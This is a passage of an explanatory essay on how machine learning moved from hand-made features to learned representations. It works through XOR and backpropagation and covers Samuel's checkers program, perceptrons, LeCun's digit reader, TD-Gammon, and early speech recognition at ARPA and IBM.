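# From Hand-Made Features to Learned Representations in Machine Learning

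## Features, representations and human concepts

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, and a recording is a long string of air-pressure readings. For decades, people who built learning systems usually began by turning such raw data into a short list of measurements they had reason to think mattered, such as edges in a picture, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) in a recording, or the safety of the king in a chess position. The program then learned how much each measurement should count. From about 2012, the year of the image classifier AlexNet, most leading systems took in the raw data and formed their own internal description of it during training. A few years later, the Go program AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games. Removing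 human ideas improved performance in several well-documented cases but not in others. Those ideas had also given people and programs a shared vocabulary for explaining decisions.

A *feature* is a measurable property of the input that a model uses to make its prediction. A *hand-made feature* is one that a person chose and wrote as a fixed computation, and *feature engineering* is the work of choosing, computing and testing such features. In a medical example from *Network representation learning systematic review* (2021), experts write a dictionary of a disease's symptoms and medications, and a program checks each clinical note against it to find the notes that report the disease. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) recounts that the features were usually fed into a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Bengio, Courville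 and Vincent (2012) wrote in *Representation Learning* that feature engineering put human ingenuity and prior knowledge to use, but that the need for it showed how little the algorithms could extract from data by themselves.

A *learned representation* is the internal numerical description of an input that a model forms in training, without a person deciding what each number stands for. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that the first layer of an image network typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and a later one to parts of familiar objects, and that engineers don't design these features.

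People have words for edges and object parts. A *human concept* is a category that people in a field name, recognise and reason with, such as "phoneme", "wing colour" or "ladder" in Go. Hand-made features nearly always encode one. A learned representation may or may not contain one, but there is a reasonable argument that it often should. Bengio and colleagues proposed the testable hypothesis that people named categories because the world's data fall into clusters, in which case a program trained on the same data could find the same clusters.

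### Exclusive-or, solved by hand and by training

A small problem, exclusive-or (XOR), shows the difference between the two kinds of feature. It has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Many real problems have the same structure. The course notes *Artificial neural networks* give the example of reviews, where "good" is evidence of a favourable opinion and "bad" of an unfavourable one, but "not" reverses both, so no fixed score for "not" can be right.

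A linear classifier answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. It cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. With both inputs off the answer must be 0, so b is zero or less. With one input on the answer must be 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then also above zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is itself zero or more. The classifier therefore answers 1 when both inputs are on, where XOR is 0. The exercise sheet *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* computes the best linear fit to XOR, which has weights of 0 and 0 and a bias of 0.5, so its output is 0.5 for every input.

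The same kind of classifier succeeds if a person adds one feature, the product x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The weights on x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ can then be 1, 1 and −2, with a bias of −0.5.

The other way out is a *hidden layer*, a row of small computing units between input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and passes the total through a simple bent function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use two hidden units and a function that keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into 0:

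- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Product x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The h₂ column matches the product column in every row, and h₁ is the sum of the inputs. The network computes the hand-made formula, but the product now comes from h₂ instead of from a person.

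### How backpropagation finds the weights

Jurafsky and Martin set those weights by hand, following a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. In practice, weights have to be found by training, and the standard method is backpropagation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) set out this method in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, noting that two other researchers had arrived at similar schemes. Their units use a smooth S-shaped curve to map each total to a value between 0 and 1. The smoothness matters because backpropagation relies on calculating how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly.

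Training starts from small random weights. If all the weights started equal, the hidden units would receive identical corrections and never come to do different jobs. In the forward pass, the program feeds in one case, computes each layer in turn, and compares the output with the right answer, called the target. In the backward pass, it works out how much each unit contributed to the error. The output unit's error signal is the gap between target and output, times the slope of the S-curve at that point. A hidden unit has no target, so its error signal is the output unit's error signal times the weight connecting the two units, times the slope of its own S-curve. The program then changes each weight by a small amount equal to a constant called the learning rate, times the error signal of the unit the weight leads to, times the activity of the unit it comes from.

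Suppose a hidden unit with activity 0.6 connects to an output unit through a weight of 0.2. The output is 0.5, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The output unit's slope is 0.25, so its error signal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the connecting weight rises by 0.5 × 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.0375. The hidden unit's slope is 0.24, so its error signal is 0.125 × 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.006, and a weight into it from an input of 1 rises by only 0.5 × 0.006 × 1 = 0.003. The weights that determine what the hidden unit responds to therefore change very little early in training.

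That fits what happens over a full run in cybertronai's *XOR*, a modern rerun with two hidden units. For about a thousand passes through the data, the outputs stay near 0.5 for every input, as the linear model's do, and then the error drops suddenly as the hidden units become useful. One hidden unit ends up responding when at least one input is on and the other when both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. The final outputs in one run were 0.24, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.22, which are further from 0 and 1 than the textbook's but all on the right side of 0.5. Training succeeded from 25 of 30 random starts and got stuck in the rest, while Rumelhart and colleagues had only two such failures in hundreds of runs.

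One of their successful networks had a single hidden unit plus direct links from input to output. After 558 sweeps through the four cases, both weights into the hidden unit were −6.4, and its bias was 2.2. The weights into the output unit were −4.2 from each input and −9.4 from the hidden unit, and its bias was 6.3. These values give outputs of roughly 0.10, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.11 for the four cases. Oddly, the hidden unit comes on only when *neither* input is on. A person would make it come on when both are on, but the network's solution works equally well.

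In a second puzzle, the network had to tell whether a string of six bits is symmetric about its middle. *Learning Internal Representations* reports that training produced a "much more elegant solution" than its authors had thought of, using only two hidden units. Weights at mirrored positions were equal and opposite, so a symmetric string cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so every half-string had a different total and only its mirror image could cancel it. Nobody had programmed this solution, but people could work it out from the weights afterwards, which is feasible in a network with six inputs and two hidden units.

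### Four meanings of "removing human concepts"

People use the phrase for operations that have little to do with one another.

The simplest approach is to remove hand-made inputs, for example by deleting the product column from the XOR data or by giving an image model pixels instead of edge counts.

Another approach is to remove hand-defined intermediate stages. An engineer could train one unit to detect "both on", check that it works, fix it in place, and train a second unit to use its output. Classical speech recognisers worked in stages like this, with phonemes as the intermediate step between sound and words. *End-to-end training* instead adjusts every stage together, from raw input to output, on the final objective. A separately trained stage need not represent a human concept, though. Jurafsky and Martin describe language models that represent each word by a list of numbers, called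 an embedding. A developer can take embeddings from a separate program and freeze them, or let the error signal adjust them along with the rest of the model. No person chose what the numbers mean in either case, though only the second is end-to-end.

Researchers can also remove human examples or labels. The answers in the XOR column are labels that somebody had to supply. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces game programs from heuristics specific to one game, through features learned from examples, to self-play, where the program generates the games it learns from. AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play. Self-play relies on the rules of the game to determine the winner, so it works poorly for tasks where only a person can judge the answer. Training can also drop labels but keep human examples. A language model can learn to predict the next word without anyone marking its answers, but all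 of its training text may be human writing.

Finally, a designer can build in structure. An *inductive bias* is an assumption, built into a model or its training, that favours some solutions over others before the model is given any data. (It is unrelated to the constant b above.) Swapping the two inputs never changes the answer to XOR, so a designer can force each hidden unit to weight both inputs equally, which cuts the two-unit network from nine adjustable numbers to seven. Image networks do something similar when they apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, which is called convolution. Other biases are vaguer. Bengio and colleagues list smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs have similar answers, and coherence, the assumption that neighbouring moments or places tend to belong to the same category.

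Every system depends on some built-in design. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes a tradition in which everything is learned from data, but even there people or an evolutionary search must design the rules that modify the connections. A claim that a program uses "no human knowledge" therefore always refers to particular kinds of knowledge, and it helps to find out which.

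### Two kinds of generalisation

*Generalisation* is performance on cases that were not in the training data. It is *in-distribution* if the new cases are of the same kind as the training cases and *out-of-distribution* if they are of a different kind.

Jurafsky and Martin give a language example of ordinary, in-distribution generalization. The training text contains "the cat gets fed" but never "gets fed" after "dog". A model that only counts word sequences therefore has no basis for predicting "fed" after "the dog gets". A model with learned embeddings can still predict it, because the numbers for "cat" and "dog" are close together. This is a real advantage of learned representations, but the sentence about the dog is still the same kind of sentence, from the same kind of text, as the training examples.

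Researchers usually test a model by splitting one body of data at random, training on one part and reporting the score on the other. Both parts come from the same cameras and hospitals and reflect the same labelers' habits, so any accidental pattern that runs through the whole collection helps the model on the test as well as in training.

XOR shows how badly this can go. If a quirk in data collection makes a third input always equal the right answer, a linear classifier can score 100% on both the training and test data by putting a weight of 1 on that input, 0 on the others and a bias of −0.5. On data where the third input is random, the same classifier gets only about half the cases right. Its perfect test score was no evidence that it had learned XOR, because the test data had the same quirk as the training data.

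A person choosing features might well have left out the third input as irrelevant, and so avoided the problem. But the same person might also leave out something that matters, which is much of the reason for learning from raw data. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* argues that a representation focused on what is relevant should withstand irrelevant changes in the input, but only a test on changed inputs can show whether a given model has such a representation. When the inputs shift but the task stays the same, researchers call the problem domain adaptation. A higher score on the original test set is weak evidence that a model will handle such a shift.

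### What was removed, and what else changed

Readers can assess most claims in this area by asking exactly what the researchers removed and whether they changed anything else at the same time. A *controlled comparison* is an experiment that adds or removes only the human concept, so any difference in the result must come from that concept.

Rumelhart and colleagues list the XOR cases twice, the second time with a third input that is 1 when the first two are both 1. A network without hidden units can solve the second version but not the first. The correct outputs and the type of network are the same in both, so the added input must account for the difference.

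Replacing the hand-made product column with a hidden layer raises the count of adjustable numbers from four to nine. It also loses a guarantee. When a network without hidden units can solve a problem, a simple learning rule is certain to find a solution, but backpropagation has no such guarantee. On this tiny problem, the human concept is simpler and more reliable, and only requires someone to think of it.

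Comparing a linear model with and without the product column would be unfair, because the linear model fails without it and the human concept would always win. A better experiment uses a hidden layer in both arms and includes the product in only one. Researchers do not always run that experiment, and published records are seldom a substitute for it. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Bengio and colleagues in 2012 listed a record error of 0.27% for systems allowed to use knowledge about images, such as convolution or artificially distorted copies of the digits, and 0.81% for systems that were not. The gap cannot be attributed to convolution or any other single idea, because the two records came from different teams with different systems, and the rules for the lower figure allowed more than one kind of image knowledge.

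## Hand-made terms and the first learned features (1956 to 1995)

Researchers wanted machines to find their own features almost from the start, and one of the earliest learning programs shows why people usually ended up supplying them. On 24 February 1956 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, demonstrated on television a checkers program that improved with play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which he published three years later, described two ways to build a learning machine. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which might eventually produce a general-purpose learner. The other was to build a highly organised system that could learn only certain things and had to be reprogrammed for each new task. Samuel chose the second because the computers of the day could run it.

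### Samuel's checkers program

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that scored worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each a hand-made feature of the board. One term counted the squares a side could move to, and another counted the empty squares with three or more of that side's pieces around them. The advantage in pieces had a fixed weight because its sign determined whether the program learned to win or to lose. Samuel wrote 38 other terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time.

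The program learned by comparing, after each move, the score it had given the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the newer score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the terms that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. The program kept a running correlation between each term and these discrepancies, and set the weights from the correlations. A term that repeatedly ranked last went to the bottom of a reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it. The program began its first series of 28 games with equal weights on an arbitrary set of terms. Over the series, its play improved from extremely poor to what observers called better than average.

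The program could choose among terms but not invent them. Samuel anticipated the complaint that a learning program ought to generate its own terms, and replied that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised". He had tried schemes that left out checkers concepts, such as describing a position only by how each side's pieces were spread around the axes of the board. None of them worked, though one such measure of spread later proved useful as a single term among the others. The hand-made list also lacked some concepts that expert players seemed to use, because Samuel could not define them.

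The closest thing to invention was a set of combined terms, each equal to 1 only when two conditions were both true. These work like the product column that solves XOR. The 27 simple terms form 351 pairs, and each pair can be combined in four ways, which gives 1,404 possible combined terms, so Samuel tried only a few. After 42 games of a second series, six of the twelve leading terms were combinations, and the top one combined mobility with control of the centre.

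In 1967, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that learning had soon reached a plateau, and he blamed the "man-generated list" of terms. Asking better players had not solved the problem, because even the best in the world could not put most of their knowledge into words. A new method, signature tables, kept the hand-made terms but sorted them into small groups and stored a separate value for every combination of readings within a group. A term could therefore count for more or less depending on the other terms in its group.

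Samuel compared the tables with the weighted sum on the same 27 terms, using moves from published master games. He scored each method by C = (L − H)/(L + H), where L is the number of alternative moves that the program rated below the master's move and H is the number it rated equal or higher. After about 184,000 moves, C was 0.48 for the tables and 0.26 for the weighted sum, which means the tables rated the master's move above 74% of the alternatives and the weighted sum rated it above 63%. The gain came from how the program combined the terms, so the list of terms cannot have been the only thing limiting the earlier version, though it was still a serious limit. The world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games of a 1965 match by mail against the program, and Samuel wrote that a program that generated its own terms was as far off as in 1959.

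The tables also fell short of expectations. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel recalled that even players below master level had found ways to lead the program into positions it played very badly. He now proposed adding more human knowledge by asking masters why bad moves were bad, since they could seldom justify a good one.

### Pandemonium and the perceptron

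People working on pattern recognition had the same problem with letters and shapes. Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, designed in the late 1950s, is a stack of small routines called demons. In the letter-reading version in Oxford University Press' textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, feature demons each detect one thing in the image, such as a horizontal bar. Each letter has a demon that adds up the evidence from the features relevant to that letter, using a weighted sum like Samuel's, and a decision demon picks the letter with the highest total.

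Selfridge wanted the program to learn its features as well as their weights. It would drop feature demons that contributed little, and make new ones by altering useful demons or joining two together. He kept the parts of the design separate partly because, as he argued in *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959), nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact. But he left open how to find good new demons among the enormous number of possible ones.

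In 1961, Uhr and Vossler built a working version of a similar idea, described in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*. Their program made small five-by-five patterns, some copied from pieces of the images it received, slid them across each new image, and discarded those that did not help it tell the classes apart. These were learned features, long before 2012, but the program found them by making candidates and testing them, with no way to calculate how to improve a poor one.

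The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt started from the random network that Samuel had passed over. Rosenblatt (1958) announced the perceptron as a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". In its basic design, light sensors feed a layer of feature units, and each feature unit turns on when enough of the sensors wired to it are active. The output is a weighted sum of the feature units. Training changes only the weights in this sum, raising or lowering those of the active feature units after a wrong answer. The wiring from the sensors to the feature units is random and fixed, so the features are neither designed by hand nor learned. Uhr and Vossler judged the performance of such random machines relatively poor.

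Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed the limits of a fixed feature layer in *Perceptrons* (1969). The perceptron's learning rule is guaranteed to succeed only if a solution exists, and the book's main results concern problems that no setting of the output weights can solve. The simplest is parity, the task of telling whether the number of black points in an image is odd.

Suppose the image has n points and no feature unit depends on more than k of them. Shuffling the points never changes the right answer, so if a perceptron solves the task, its score averaged over all possible shufflings solves it too. That averaged score depends only on m, the number of black points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. The right answer flips each time m increases by one, so the score must cross zero n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross zero at most k times, so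 k must be at least n, and at least one feature unit must depend on the entire image. XOR is the case with two points, where the product x₁x₂ is the unit that depends on both.

Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed limit on k is enough to tell whether a figure of arbitrary size is in one piece. These results don't rule out networks with more layers. They do imply that the perceptron's learning guarantee is only as useful as its features, which someone has to get right beforehand. In the book, Minsky and Papert guessed that extending the method to several layers would prove "sterile", but they called the question an important one for research.

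### Hidden units that learned family relations

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used backpropagation, which passes the error back to the hidden layers, to train the feature layer. Their 1986 *Nature* paper, *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, contrasts this with the perceptron, whose units between input and output do not learn representations because their incoming connections are fixed.

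The paper's best-known experiment uses two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and identical structure. The network receives a person and a relationship and must output all the relatives who fit. For "Colin" and "aunt", the right answer is Jennifer and Margaret. Each of the 24 people has a separate input unit, so the input doesn't indicate that Colin is English, young, or related to anyone. The network encodes each person in a layer of only six hidden units before combining that person with the relationship.

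The two trees contain 104 facts of this kind. The network was trained on 100 of them, for 1,500 passes, and then answered the other four correctly. The weights into the six units showed that one unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same internal description as the matching Italian, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

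The network learned the human concepts of generation and branch without anyone putting them in. This is a good early example of the overlap that Bengio and colleagues later predicted, but it is also a very favourable case. The researchers designed the data so that those concepts would be an efficient way to store it, and the relationships they gave the network, such as "aunt", were already human concepts. Four test questions are also too few to measure a success rate.

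### LeCun's digit reader

Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories tried learned features on a practical task in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They trained on 7,291 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and tested on another 2,007.

The network takes a 16-by-16-pixel image as input. Its first hidden layer has twelve grids of 64 units, and each unit receives input from only a five-by-five patch. All the units in a grid apply the same 25 weights, which makes this an early use of convolution. This layer has 19,968 connections but only 1,068 adjustable numbers. A second layer processes the first layer's output in much the same way and feeds 30 ordinary hidden units, which feed ten outputs, one per digit. The full network has 9,760 adjustable numbers.

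The network misclassified 5.0% of the test digits, or 102 of them. To cut the error rate to 1% on the digits it classified, the team had to let it reject 12.1% of the test set. An earlier system from the same group had also slid small pattern detectors across the image, but people had laboriously designed those detectors by hand, while the new network learned their weights in training.

People no longer specified what each detector should look for, but they still assumed that useful patterns are small and that a pattern worth finding in one place is worth finding in another. They also kept some of the preparation. Other people's software first located the postcode and cut it into digits, and a further step scaled every digit to the same size.

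In a separate 1989 report, *Generalization and Network Design Strategies*, LeCun tested how much such assumptions contribute by comparing five networks, using 320 digits for training and 160 for testing. A network with one ordinary hidden layer got 87% of the test digits right. One with two layers of small patches, but no shared weights, got 88.5%. Sharing weights in the first layer raised this to 94%, and sharing them in both layers, with more grids of detectors, raised it to 98.4%. The networks also differ in size, so the gains can't be credited entirely to the assumptions, and with only 160 test digits, a single digit changes the score by more than half a percentage point. Even so, the best network had the fewest adjustable numbers of the five. The gain came from human knowledge about images, built into the network as an inductive bias instead of a list of features. Later image networks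 kept that bias and grew much larger.

### Backgammon with and without hand-made features

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, took up Samuel's question in backgammon, and his programs provide one of the earliest comparisons of learned and hand-made features at a high level of play. His program Neurogammon learned from positions in which a human expert had marked the better moves. Its input included the board and features that Tesauro designed, such as the strength of a blockade and the chance that the opponent would hit an exposed piece. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

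TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. Its network estimated who would win, and after each move, training shifted the estimate for the earlier position towards the estimate for the later one. At the end of the game, it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. This method, temporal-difference learning (the "TD" in the name), closely resembles Samuel's comparison of scores, but Samuel's corrections changed only the weights on his terms, whereas Tesauro's also passed back into the hidden units and changed the features.

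In the first experiments, the network received only the position of the pieces. Tesauro (1995) reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that this network reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon. Adding Neurogammon's hand-made features produced TD-Gammon 1.0, which was far stronger than either. Later versions trained for longer and searched further ahead.

| Program | Input | Hidden units | Training | Result |
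|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | Board and hand-made features | – | Moves marked by an expert | Won the 1989 Computer Olympiad |
| Early TD network | Board only | 40 | Self-play, levelling off near 200,000 games | About equal to Neurogammon |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | Board and hand-made features | 80 | 300,000 games of self-play | Lost 13 points in 51 games against top players |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | Board and hand-made features | 80 | 1,500,000 games of self-play | Lost 1 point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion |

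The draw between Neurogammon and the board-only network does not isolate the value of the features, because the source of the training also changed. Self-play may have made up for the missing features. Comparing the board-only network with TD-Gammon 1.0 is closer to a controlled test, since both learned by self-play, and here the hand-made features clearly seem to have helped. But TD-Gammon 1.0 also had twice as many hidden units as Tesauro's largest board-only network, which had 40, so some of the improvement may have come from size. A much larger board-only network with much more training might also have closed the gap, but testing this would have taken too much computation in the early 1990s.

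"Board only" is also slightly overstated. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the encoding uses four numbers per player for each point on the board. One marks a lone piece, which the opponent can hit, and another marks two or more, which stop the opponent from landing there. A player would recognise both distinctions, but they follow directly from the rules and are much simpler than a formula for the strength of a blockade.

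Tesauro examined the weights of the board-only network and found patterns that roughly matched features a knowledgeable player might have designed. He described learning such features as a goal of game-learning research since Samuel. With certain opening rolls, most experts used to leave a piece exposed to try to claim a valuable point on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost pieces. Long series of simulated games supported this choice, and tournament players changed how they played those rolls.

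Backgammon may be an unusually easy game to learn in this way, because the dice force a program into varied positions even when it plays badly. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair tested this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998). They dropped temporal-difference learning and let a network play against slightly altered copies of itself, moving its weights a little towards any copy that beat it. The network played respectably, though not as well as TD-Gammon, and they concluded that much of Tesauro's success came from the choice of game.

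## Speech recognition from linguists' rules to plain letters (1971 to 2026)

A speech recogniser used human ideas at every stage, whereas a backgammon program of the early 1990s used them mainly in its list of input features. People decided how to measure the sound, which phonemes to look for, how to spell each word in phonemes, and which sequences of words counted as English. Over about fifty years, researchers removed most of these human decisions, usually one stage at a time.

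### The ARPA project

In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department, began a five-year project on speech understanding. The agency asked for a system that could process connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Several prominent linguists and phoneticians advised the teams.

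Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how well a recogniser could work using human concepts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes independent programs called knowledge sources. One sorted stretches of sound into phonetic classes, and others recognised words, parsed phrases or predicted words that the system had not yet detected. They communicated through a shared database, the blackboard, which had separate levels for syllables, words, phrases and so on. Any knowledge source could post a hypothesis there with a credibility rating, and a new hypothesis could trigger other knowledge sources. If the sound left it unclear whether the speaker had said "till" or "tell", and "rings" or "brings", the system could keep all four versions of "tell Bob rings" until it had other evidence to choose between them. Some of that evidence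 came from grammar. For example, once the system had ruled out every noun and adjective at one point in a sentence, it could rule out an adjective just before that point. Hearsay-II interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly.

Harpy, from the same university, compiled its knowledge in advance into a single network, in which every path was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence. While working through a recording, it kept only the paths that scored close to the best one so far, a method called beam search. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy had a word error rate of 3% on a 1,011-word task and got the meaning wrong 5% of the time. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Reddy counted the project among the few in artificial intelligence where adding knowledge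 had demonstrably made programs both faster and more accurate.

Harpy's network came from Dragon, a 1974 program by the graduate students Jim and Janet Baker that put all its knowledge into one probabilistic model. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for the first Hearsay, but Dragon ran five to ten times slower. People who were there disagree about which system was best. Reddy ranks Harpy and Hearsay-II first, while Frederick Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), calls Dragon clearly the best. Both had ties to the systems they favoured, since Reddy had worked on Harpy and Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group, later hired the Bakers. The published figures favour Harpy. Harpy also makes it hard to draw a simple lesson from the project, as Richard Sutton later did when he used speech recognition as evidence for general methods over human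 knowledge. Harpy dropped Dragon's transition probabilities and kept the pronunciations and the grammar, but it also owed much of its success to efficient search.

### IBM and the noisy channel

IBM started its speech recognition group in 1972, three years after John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing people in the field to "mad inventors". Pierce argued that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language. Liberman (2010) recounts in *Fred Jelinek* that the letter drove most American companies and academics out of the field or into very limited problems. According to Jelinek, IBM went ahead because it feared that customers would run out of uses for faster computers, and speech recognition would need a lot of computing power.

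Jelinek was an information theorist, and the group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker has a string of words W in mind. The voice, the room, the microphone and the signal processor turn it into an acoustic record A, and the recogniser has to find the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A).

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). IBM called P(A|W) the acoustic model and P(W) the language model.

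Suppose the sound fits "till Bob rings" slightly better than "tell Bob rings", so P(A|W) is 0.006 for "till" and 0.004 for "tell". But the "tell" phrase is ten times as common, with P(W) at 0.00001 against 0.000001. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.000000006 for "till" and 0.00000004 for "tell", so the recogniser picks "tell". Hearsay-II would have needed a rule to choose between the phrases, but this recogniser uses probabilities that a program can estimate from data. The program needs transcribed recordings for the acoustic model and only text for the language model.

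For the acoustic model, IBM's signal processor matched each hundredth of a second of speech to the nearest of 200 reference sounds and recorded that sound's label. A *hidden Markov model* treats the string of labels as the output of a chain of states. At each step, the model emits a label and either stays in its current state or moves on, all with fixed probabilities. The states are hidden because the recogniser receives only the labels. A state with an 80% chance of repeating lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps on average, or a twentieth of a second, but it can last longer if a speaker draws out the sound. A standard algorithm estimates the probabilities from recordings without anyone having to mark where one sound ends and the next begins.

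People still supplied the list of states. A pronunciation lexicon spelled each word as a string of phones, which are roughly phonemes, so "table" was T-EI-B-L. The model for a word was a chain of the models for its phones. Neighbouring sounds alter one another, so IBM later used a different model of each phone for each pair of neighbours. With about 50 phones, that would take 50³ = 125,000 models, too many to estimate, so the group automatically merged similar contexts.

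The language model was cruder. It predicted each word from the two before it by counting three-word sequences, called trigrams:

P(w₃|w₁,w₂) ≈ C(w₁,w₂,w₃) / C(w₁,w₂),

where C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. If "in the" occurs 1,000 times and "in the house" 20 times, the probability of "house" after "in the" is 0.02. The trouble is that speakers constantly use trigrams that the text happens not to contain, and a probability of zero guarantees an error. IBM therefore mixed the trigram estimate with estimates based on one preceding word and on none. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word that never followed the pair, but follows the second word of the pair 1% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all text, gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0031.

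In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), Brown and Mercer, two members of the group, recall looking for natural English text with only 1,000 different words. They rejected IBM manuals, Voice of America broadcasts in "Basic English", and children's books that typists had already keyed in for them, because all had too many different words. Fred Damerau, a linguist at the laboratory, then suggested American patents on lasers. Later they got about 100 million words of legal depositions that IBM had digitised while fighting an antitrust suit.

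The group's dictation system, Tangora, was designed for 5,000 words and later handled 20,000. Users had to pause between words and train it on their own voices, but it dealt with sentences from real office letters, which were much less predictable than ARPA's. Jelinek measures this difficulty by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser has to choose between at each point, and puts ARPA's grammar at only 2. The artificial grammar IBM started with had a perplexity of about 7.

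### Parts of speech and the "fire a linguist" remark

Nobody at IBM thought trigrams were a good theory of English. In *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, Liberman (writing as myl, 2010) says that Jelinek's favourite adjective for such models was "moronic", which Liberman took as a sincere challenge to do better. Stan Petrick, one of three linguists IBM lent to the group at the start, promised to "make a little grammar" but never did.

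The group also hoped to improve the language model by taking into account the parts of speech of the preceding words. Jelinek reports that this did not help, though the tagging method found wide use elsewhere. He gives no figures or details of the test, so this is an expert's recollection and not a measured result. One likely reason is that the two preceding words already provide most of the information that their parts of speech would add. Grouping word histories with decision trees, a more sophisticated statistical method, did help, but too little to justify the complication.

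Jelinek is now best known for a joke about firing linguists, which has become harsher in retellings. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* cites Jurafsky and Martin's textbook for his own recollection of the line, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up", which he dated to a workshop in December 1988. The published proceedings do not include it. The speech researcher Roger Moore remembered a version with "fire" from a 1985 workshop, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (2011) adds the words "my payroll goes down". In Jelinek's version nobody is fired, and the three linguists on loan had in fact returned to their own department. Jelinek later accepted that he had said something like it but denied any hostility to linguistics. Brown and Mercer say much the same, explaining that they "just didn't know any linguistics."

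The joke is weak evidence, because a recogniser that engineers improve every month will get better after anybody leaves. IBM also kept a good deal of linguistics. The phones and the lexicon were linguists' concepts, and in 1987 the group commissioned Lancaster University to build a treebank, a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. Jelinek wanted quantity more than expert quality, so ordinary native speakers did the marking. ARPA's teams had written grammar as rules, but IBM now supplied it as labelled examples for a program to count.

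Liberman thinks Jelinek's greatest influence was on how the field settled arguments. IBM compared methods on fixed training and test data with a score chosen in advance, and in 1986 the renamed agency, DARPA, made rival research groups do the same. Many researchers complained that it felt like going back to kindergarten. But small gains accumulated over decades, and researchers now accepted a linguistic idea only if it lowered the error rate.

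### Replacing phones with sounds found by machine

IBM also tested the phones in its own recognizer. In *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System*, Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988) objected that phonetic spellings depend on expert knowledge that is subjective, hard to extract and prone to error. Models of whole words had outperformed phone-based ones when there was enough data, but each user had to record every word several times, which was impractical for a vocabulary of thousands.

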